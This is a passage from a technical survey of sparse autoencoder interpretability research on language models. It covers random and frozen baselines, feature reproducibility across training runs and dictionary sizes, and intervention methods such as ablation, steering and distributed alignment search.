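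- A frozen encoder has random input weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation. After 5% of ordinary training, most of one SAE's atoms had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

The researchers trained these versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 73,728 atoms for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe an atom from the examples that activated it most strongly, and another use the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. To test editing, they used the RAVEL benchmark. For example, it swaps some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language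 people speak there.

The paper's main claim is that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single frozen version achieved all three scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one atom | Probing with five atoms | Editing |
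|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but was much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but not on probing. With five atoms, probes on the trained SAE were wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best frozen version.

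An appendix compares trained and frozen SAEs over three random seeds, using 30 pairs that cover both models and two types of SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing with one atom, and in 20 of 30 for editing. One of the frozen SAEs evidently failed to train, since it explained none of the variance and probed at chance, so these counts slightly overstate the trained SAEs' advantage. But three seeds are too few to show that the remaining pairs are equal. It would be fairer to say that the frozen SAEs get surprisingly close to the trained ones than that they match them.

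Some of the ties between trained and frozen SAEs on editing are uninformative because editing hardly worked with either. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and frozen ones scored 0.48 to 0.52.

### How random are the frozen versions?

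The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each atom turn by up to 37° from its random starting direction. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close matches but still allows partial ones.

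A stricter limit, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, gives a better test because an atom can then reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. At this limit, editing scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. The editing score is still high for a dictionary that has learned so little, but the benchmark trains a mask to choose which coefficients to swap, so it can combine many poor atoms into one good edit. The score is therefore limited evidence about individual atoms.

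Chanin used two simpler controls on a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma. One shuffles the atoms in the decoder, so that each coefficient is paired with the wrong direction. The other randomizes the whole SAE and adjusts its threshold so that the same number of atoms are active.

| Version | Probing with five atoms | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
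| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling doesn't affect probing or interpretability scores because both depend only on when an atom is active, not on its direction. So it is not very surprising that an SAE with a frozen decoder scores high on interpretability, since its encoder was trained normally. The relevant control for that score is the SAE with a frozen encoder, which did much worse. Only about 30% of its atoms scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

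The fully random SAE lost clearly on all three tests, but its scores would look respectable without a comparison. Among thousands of random projections, some will correlate with almost any topic. An SAE can therefore reach a probing accuracy close to 0.74 without learning anything, even though random guessing would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right.

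### SAEs trained on untrained networks

An SAE might also describe a network's activations well without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on three random versions. For the first, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. For the second, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. The third used Pythia's published weights from before training.

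A negative control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The word "dog" then had a different vector at each occurrence, so the activations contained no consistent information about the text.

To score interpretability, a language model described each atom, and a judge used the description to decide whether highlighted tokens activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures such as variance explained were also broadly similar for trained and random models, and in many cases much worse for the noise control. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained and random one-layer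 transformers.

One popular measure is how much worse the model predicts text when a layer's activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. It can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text terribly with or without the SAE.

### How a random network passes on the structure of text

The text itself helps explain these results. It is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. An SAE can therefore learn an atom for the word "papers" even though the network has learned nothing, and a judge will find that atom very easy to describe.

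Random weights don't destroy this structure. Multiplying by a random matrix changes the atoms but not the sparse code, just as a change of basis does. Nonlinear layers could scramble the code, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks tended to make data look sparser. SAEs could reconstruct the networks' outputs with sparser codes than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open whether real random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or create more of it.

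Atoms from an untrained network can respond to a word regardless of its meaning. In Pythia-6.9B before training, for example, one atom in layer 12 responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The pattern is easy to see in the atom's strongest examples, but it only indicates which word is present. Ideally, a trained network would also distinguish between the word's meanings.

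### Measures that do separate them

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how an atom's activity spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token t across its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

An atom that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose through the layers, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in random models.

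High entropy combined with an accurate description is much better evidence of learning than the average interpretability score. The trained model had atoms that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas atoms in the random models generally became harder to describe as they responded to more tokens. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its descriptions predicted nothing.

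Other tests also separate trained from random networks. In response to this debate, *SAEBench* (2025), the paper behind the standard benchmark, compared SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model were clearly better on most measures that use labelled concepts, especially sparse probing. However, probes applied directly to the activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Better activations could therefore explain much of the SAEs' advantage. The atom-removal test again incorrectly scored the random model higher.

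*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw coordinates of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. In randomly initialised versions of the models, none of 175 candidates passed the detection threshold in Qwen or Gemma, but 11 passed in Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. A search that used no labels found only one candidate across the three random models, a meaningless group that included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

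A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the random-transformer results but attributed part of them to the particular labelling method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model. Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They leave open the possibility that SAEs capture something extra from trained transformers, but deny that average interpretability scores can show it.

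Retraining the SAE may be another way to tell a trained network from an untrained one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also have high interpretability scores, but their atoms do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

### What each control can rule out

Each control removes a different explanation for a high score, so the right one depends on the claim.

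| Control | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled decoder | The score ignores the atoms' directions |
| Fully random SAE with the same sparsity | A large collection of arbitrary projections is enough |
| Frozen decoder | A trained encoder can reach the score with arbitrary atoms |
| Frozen encoder | Arbitrary activation patterns are enough |
| Untrained network | The text and the architecture explain the score without any learning |
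| Fresh noise for every token | The labelling method gives high scores to anything |

A tie between a frozen SAE and a trained one is harder to interpret than a win for the trained one, because either the trained SAE has learned little of value or the test is too easy to show what it has learned. Synthetic data can help distinguish these cases, and results so far suggest that easy tests are at least part of the problem. When Chanin probed for single planted features using 16 atoms, the probes were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between an SAE's atoms and the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

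## Repeated runs: do independent decompositions agree?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can test identifiability without one by training a second SAE and checking whether it finds the same atoms as the first. Identifiability requires that the activations and the training objective single out one dictionary, so it fails if the two runs find different atoms. Changing the text or the dictionary size between runs makes the test harder, and a variable the network uses should still appear after both changes.

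If there is a single correct dictionary, runs that all find it will agree, but runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

Atoms have no fixed order, so researchers must pair them before comparing dictionaries. They compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

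Some researchers then report the average cosine of the pairs, and others report the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. The two numbers can give very different impressions. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.79, which suggests much better agreement than reporting that 40% of the atoms have no match above the threshold.

Two random dictionaries with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions would have an average best-match cosine of only about 0.15, so a pair of dictionaries at 0.5 is far from chance. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so two atoms that count as a match can still point in noticeably different directions.

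Comparing codes requires running both SAEs on the same inputs and using the pairing to match their coefficients. Nelson and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of atoms active in both codes by the number active in either. If each code uses 40 atoms and they share 23, the overlap is 23/57, or 0.40.

### Same data, different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the SAEs' random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.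 Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did in a 131,072-atom SAE for Llama 3 8B.

This result was surprising because *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of more than 90% overlap came from smaller ReLU SAEs. In their own experiments, overlap fell as they added atoms or allowed more atoms to be active, and rose with longer training.

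The share of features unique to one SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single run therefore misses features that an analyst would want to know about.

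Song and colleagues were much more optimistic. They found an average cosine of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds. Part of the difference is due to the measure, because pairs below the threshold still contribute to an average, and they did not require the encoders to match. But their figures imply that at least about half of their pairs had a cosine above 0.7, so the SAEs may really have been more stable. Their dictionaries were half the size and described the residual stream instead of an MLP. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

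The two groups also disagree about which architecture gives more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia. Many atoms in the ReLU SAEs that Song and colleagues trained were almost never active, and these matched poorly, which lowered the average.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each atom reappeared in the other runs. In the table, stable atoms are those that reappeared at least 95% of the time, and unstable atoms are those that reappeared at most 5% of the time.

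| SAE type | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is more stable than the first TopK SAE at similar accuracy, but it uses almost three times as many atoms per token. More training does not seem to remove the instability. For a TopK SAE with 64 active atoms, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

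The unstable atoms differ from run to run, but together they occupy a similar region of activation space each time. The researchers reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 on nearly every run, while the atoms for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For features like these, the plane may be a better unit of analysis than any direction within it. In GPT-2, however, the region had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so agreement on the region still leaves much undetermined.

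### What happens as dictionaries grow

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms by moving atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-atom SAE. Adding unmatched atoms, such as one for the phrase "make sure", usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had missed something. Adding matched atoms usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

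Some atoms in the larger dictionaries were specialised versions of a more general atom, a pattern known as feature splitting. Others resembled several smaller-dictionary atoms at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, needs two atoms to describe a coloured shape, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has a coefficient of 1, using a combined atom reduces the sum of the coefficients from 2 to 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" atom over separate "blue" and "square" atoms when the dictionary has room.

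To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the atoms of a 49,152-atom dictionary, treating the atoms as activations. The second SAE split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and the remainder could be what makes the Einstein atom specific to Einstein.

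### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of atoms could exist despite this variation. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed list, and that no small combination of those atoms nearly cancels out. They ask what an SAE learns if its dictionary is too small to hold the whole list.

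Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. The recovery principle is that an SAE with m atoms learns a close copy of every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on the size of either dictionary. An SAE could learn the m most common atoms and leave only errors from the rest. Any SAE that does nearly as well must represent every atom whose absence would cost much more than that. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, while those that already qualified remain.

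The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the correct K and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also assumes that no atom always accompanies another, although a second theorem covers hierarchies such as "dog" and "poodle". The second theorem guarantees that the SAE identifies which inputs activate each feature, but not the feature's exact direction. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as √m, which is about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096, ignoring constants.

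The principle predicts that many atoms in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both sets of text, and a large enough SAE should contain both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts and generally allowed more active atoms in the larger SAEs.

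| Atoms | Match with another seed, Gemini | Match in every larger SAE, Gemini | Match in every larger SAE, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

These shares are much higher than the theorem guarantees. At 32,768 atoms, almost as many Gemini atoms reappear when the size changes as when the seed changes, so most of the disagreement between sizes may be ordinary variation between runs. At 512 atoms, size matters much more than the seed.

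For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match, compared with typically about 1% of principal components and at most 15%. PCA is an easy baseline because its directions can rotate freely when their variances are nearly equal. K-means would be a harder baseline, since clusters of similar texts might recur across collections even if the model had no atomic features.

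In the test of the third prediction, one atom in the 512-atom Gemini SAE responded to most words beginning with "a". In the 2,048-atom SAE, the best general atom for "a" words responded to only 24% of those beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because more specific atoms responded to the others instead. The 131,072-atom SAE had specific atoms and also a general one that responded to at least 93% of each group tested. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active atoms as the largest. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs mix features when they have too few active atoms.

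It may also explain Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 SAEs used about 35 to 44 active atoms at every size, so the largest may have had plenty of atoms but too few active at once. Peng and colleagues call the resulting mixtures molecules, and write atoms from small SAEs as combinations of atoms from their largest one. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, writing atoms from large SAEs as combinations of parts that resemble atoms from small ones. Both calculations are possible, so neither can show which SAE contains the indivisible units. The return of the general "a" feature is better evidence for Peng and colleagues' view, though it has so far been found only in embedding models.

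### Are the missing features just rare?

Rare features should be harder to reproduce because they contribute little to the loss. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, atoms active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most common atoms averaged 0.96. Peng and colleagues found that frequency predicted which atoms would survive in larger dictionaries. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a surviving atom was more common than a non-surviving one 80% to 92% of the time.

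But rarity explains less of the disagreement between seeds than these comparisons suggest. In Song and colleagues' data, only 16% of atoms were active on fewer than about 54 tokens per million. If all these atoms had matched perfectly, the average cosine would have risen only from about 0.83 to 0.87. Their five frequency groups account for about 6% of the variance in similarity, so atoms of similar frequency differ widely in how well they match. Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared features that were active more often than some features shared by all nine SAEs.

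Unstable atoms matter less to the network than stable ones, and their rarity does not fully explain the difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, unstable atoms were active about 40% as often as stable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, but this still harmed the model's predictions much less. Unstable atoms were also more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

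### Can a better SAE make the codes agree?

Nelson and colleagues tested whether changes based on their identifiability theorem make SAEs more stable. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) combines signed coefficients with the penalty on overlapping atoms, and another version also uses the five-step encoder. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time.

| Version | Squared error | Average cosine of paired atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
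|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Both signs allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE (both signs and penalty) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The standard SAE's dictionary looks fairly stable, but two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active atoms on a typical input. Allowing both signs raises this to about 31. Adding the penalty lowers it to about 28, so the penalty does not explain the improvement over TopK. On the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raises the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59.

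The penalty seems to improve the dictionary in a way that the simple encoder can't use. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search that adds one atom at a time, the penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.40 to 0.47. The five-step encoder, which was meant to close this gap, reconstructed activations best, but its atoms and codes agreed least across runs.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed these differences, since all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

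### Agreeing on the wrong decomposition

Runs can agree because they share an initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group find matching features in SAEs for neighbouring layers. Korznikov and colleagues observed that most atoms barely move early in training, which makes this explanation more plausible.

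A shared training objective can have the same effect. Suppose every run learns the nine coloured shapes instead of the three colours and three shapes. The runs would agree perfectly, with an average cosine of 1, but each atom would have a cosine of only 0.71 with the colour and the shape that it combines. At the usual threshold of 0.7, "blue square" would count as a match for "blue". Peng and colleagues' test has the same weakness. In their 2,048-atom SAE, the direction for "ab" includes a substantial amount of the general "a" direction. If the general "a" direction is perpendicular to the purer "ab" atom in the largest SAE, the two "ab" directions still have a cosine of about 0.92.

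SAEs can also disagree with one another even when each recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with one another at only 0.77 because each had used its spare atoms differently. Song and colleagues suggest treating agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on how well the SAEs recover the true features. This bound held in their experiments, but the coloured shapes show that it can fail.

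A better test changes the assumptions that the runs share. Liu and Han did this by comparing ICA with SAEs, and the two sets of directions matched only partly. Peng and colleagues instead compared different networks, looking at when features were active in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, including ones for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. These matches are unlikely to be accidents of one network's training, but they could reflect patterns in the text that both models represent but neither uses.

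## Interventions: does the network respond to the direction?

A network can represent a pattern without using it. To find out whether it uses a direction, researchers change the activation along that direction and measure what happens downstream.

In the earlier worked example, the activation was (3, 1) and the next unit had weights (2, 1), so it received 7. Adding (1, −2) to the activation gives (4, −1), and the unit still receives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If a network stored a document's language along that direction, an analyst could read the language from the activation perfectly, but the next unit would not respond to it.

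There are three common interventions. For a direction v of length one, they replace the activation h with:

- h − (v·h − m)v, for ablation
- h + αv, for steering
- h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, for swapping

Ablation sets the projection to a constant m, usually zero or its average, which shows whether the network needs the information. Steering adds a chosen amount α to the projection, which shows whether the output responds to the direction. Swapping replaces the projection with the one from a second input, whose activation is h′. The new value is one that really occurs, although the network might never produce it together with the rest of h.

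Any large enough change to a network's activations affects its output, so the effect of moving them along a candidate feature's direction means little until we compare it with the effect of equally large changes in other directions. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over which directions to use for comparison.

### Activation plateaus

The interference that superposition causes could build up over many layers unless the network suppresses it. If the network does suppress it, small changes to an activation should have little effect, and a change concentrated in one feature should start to have an effect at a smaller size than a change spread over many.

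Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, tested both predictions by altering the residual stream early in GPT-2 Small and measuring the change in the model's output. The output barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40°, but it changed immediately when the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus.

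To test the second prediction, Heimersheim moved real activations towards other real activations, on the theory that two activations differ by at most a few hundred features. These activations left the plateau sooner than those moved towards random vectors.

That second result now looks doubtful. A step from h towards a target t has the direction t − h, so it partly erases the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) removed this effect by using the difference between two activations unrelated to h. Real differences then had almost the same effect as random ones with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note expressing less confidence in the original comparison. The plateau result is less affected, because that experiment varied the starting point and not the type of direction.

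Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAE atoms that were inactive in the text. For every SAE, these atoms had more effect on average than uniformly random directions. They had more effect than the covariance-matched differences for some SAEs and less for others. Atoms from sparser SAEs had larger effects, but this doesn't necessarily make them more natural, since an SAE with too few active atoms tends to mix features that occur together.

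*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that combinations of SAE atoms lack the plateaus that real activations have, even when the combinations copy statistical and geometric properties of real activations. If SAE atoms were all that mattered, these combinations should have plateaus too, so the list of active atoms is missing something about real activations.

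### Are features more sensitive than their mixtures?

A 2026 experiment tested a more specific prediction, called feature-specific error correction. If a network suppresses interference but preserves features, it should respond more readily to a single feature direction than to a mixture of two.

The researchers rotated activations towards each direction and towards mixtures of the two, keeping the activation's length constant. They recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network passed a threshold. Let a and b be the amounts of change along the two directions at that point, each divided by the amount needed when changing that direction alone. The researchers fitted

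|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle, and a mixture needs the same size push as either direction alone. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push. An equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, a factor that approaches 1.41 as p grows.

The strictest control used directions made by averaging the differences between randomly paired activations. These directions inherit the covariance of real activations but have no shared meaning. The contrastive directions came from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The table shows the results for an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, with the extra push that each average exponent implies.

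| Directions | Average p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| SAE atoms | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

On average, SAE atoms differ from even the strictest control, which is better evidence than a difference from purely random directions. But the effect is small, and the test covered only the 33 most active atoms in one SAE, so rarer atoms may behave differently. The contrastive result held in six model families.

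The exponent p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones. It also fell towards 2 when they did this to the true features of a toy network, so the effect may look weaker than it is when candidate directions only approximate the features. But early attempts to find features by maximising p produced directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent may be necessary for a feature but does not seem to be sufficient.

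### How sharply the loss depends on a direction

Another approach changes the network's weights and uses the local learning coefficient, λ, to measure how easily this disturbs a feature. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If the loss curves upwards in k directions and is perfectly flat in the rest, λ is k/2, so a larger λ means the loss constrains more of the weights.

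Feature-targeted estimates use a loss for a single direction. The functional version sets projections below a threshold to zero, then measures how much the projection onto that direction changes. The behavioural version inserts the changed projection into the original network and measures the effect on its predictions.

Researchers estimated both for 500 SAE features and 500 random directions in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, and compared these estimates with simpler ablation tests. The table gives the error rate of the best single cutoff for telling SAE features from random directions, where guessing would give 50%.

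| Measure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Functional estimate | 0.4% |
| Effect of ablation on predictions, for the 16 strongest activations | 1% |
| Sparsity of the ablation effect, for the 8 strongest activations | 4.6% |
| Behavioural estimate | 8.5% |

The functional estimates averaged 61 for SAE features and 22 for random directions. This clearly separates the two groups, but it is less clear what the difference means. A random direction mixes many features, so one might expect it to depend on more of the weights than an SAE feature does. The researchers did not know beforehand which group would score higher.

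The random directions also didn't match the covariance of the activations, a weakness that Lee and Heimersheim found in earlier comparisons. If activations vary more along SAE atoms, the functional loss is larger. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the true λ, but it can change a numerical estimate of it. The ablation tests have a similar problem, because SAE projections have heavier tails, so removing their strongest activations is a bigger change. Repeating the tests with covariance-matched directions would show how much of the separation remains.

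### Testing a specific variable by swapping

These experiments test whether a direction matters, but not what it does. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether part of an activation plays the role of a particular variable in a proposed algorithm.

Suppose a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping, then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second, then picks the name in the other position. To test this, an analyst runs the model on a source sentence that lists the names in the opposite order, copies the part of the activation that supposedly stores the position, and inserts it into a run on the original sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now choose "John".

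An alignment map determines which part of the activation to copy. It re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The analyst swaps those coordinates and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map, usually a rotation, to make the swaps succeed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

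Makelov, Lange and colleagues (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, 2024) used DAS to find one direction for name position in the residual stream. Swapping the activation's component along this direction reversed the model's preference in 75% of cases, compared with 55% for swapping the entire activation. The attention heads that earlier research identified as the source of the position signal also wrote to this direction during normal runs. Together, these results are good evidence for a natural variable, because they cover how the network produces the information as well as how it responds to it.

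### Success through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that the network does not normally use. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then adds the third value to −2 times the second, so its output is x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives

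(1, 0, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, 0) = (3, −2, 1)

The output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5, the same as if the direction had carried the input. The swap produced this output by taking the difference between the inputs from the first unit and using it to activate the second, although neither unit helps compute the output in a normal run.

The researchers looked for the same thing in GPT-2 by training a direction inside an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. They then removed the component of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the average preference has reversed.

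| Swapped part | Reduction in preference for the original name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream direction | 141% | 75% |
| Its component that later heads can read | 128% | 63% |
| MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| Its component that affects the MLP's output | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that has no effect by itself. When the researchers randomized the MLP's weights and trained a new direction, the new direction had an even larger effect. They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. One direction could switch the model's answer from one landmark's location to another's, even in layers where swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

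Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions because a faithful direction can also have a component that later weights ignore. For example, the third unit in the toy network carries the input, but swapping only the component of its direction that affects the output produces 1.8 instead of 5.

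The control does fail in the toy network. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which makes it look more faithful than the correct one. Rescaling the remaining component to length one does not help, because both swaps then produce 5. The control is more informative in GPT-2, where the output has many dimensions, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

Wu and colleagues also argue that reversing 4% of answers is a failure to find a variable, not a misleading success. A large reduction in preference can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference for it, but the model still ranks that name first. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one component could contribute without reversing many answers.

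The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it could learn just to return the second answer. Training on many facts and testing on others would be a much better test of whether the direction represents a general variable.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

A rotation can find only variables stored along straight directions, and some variables follow curves. Nonlinear maps could find those too, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that allowing such maps without further restrictions makes the test meaningless.

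The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, and that no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer. For every possible output, each layer must also have some activation that produces it. The network needs enough units to match the algorithm's structure, and both must solve the task. Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap between inputs.

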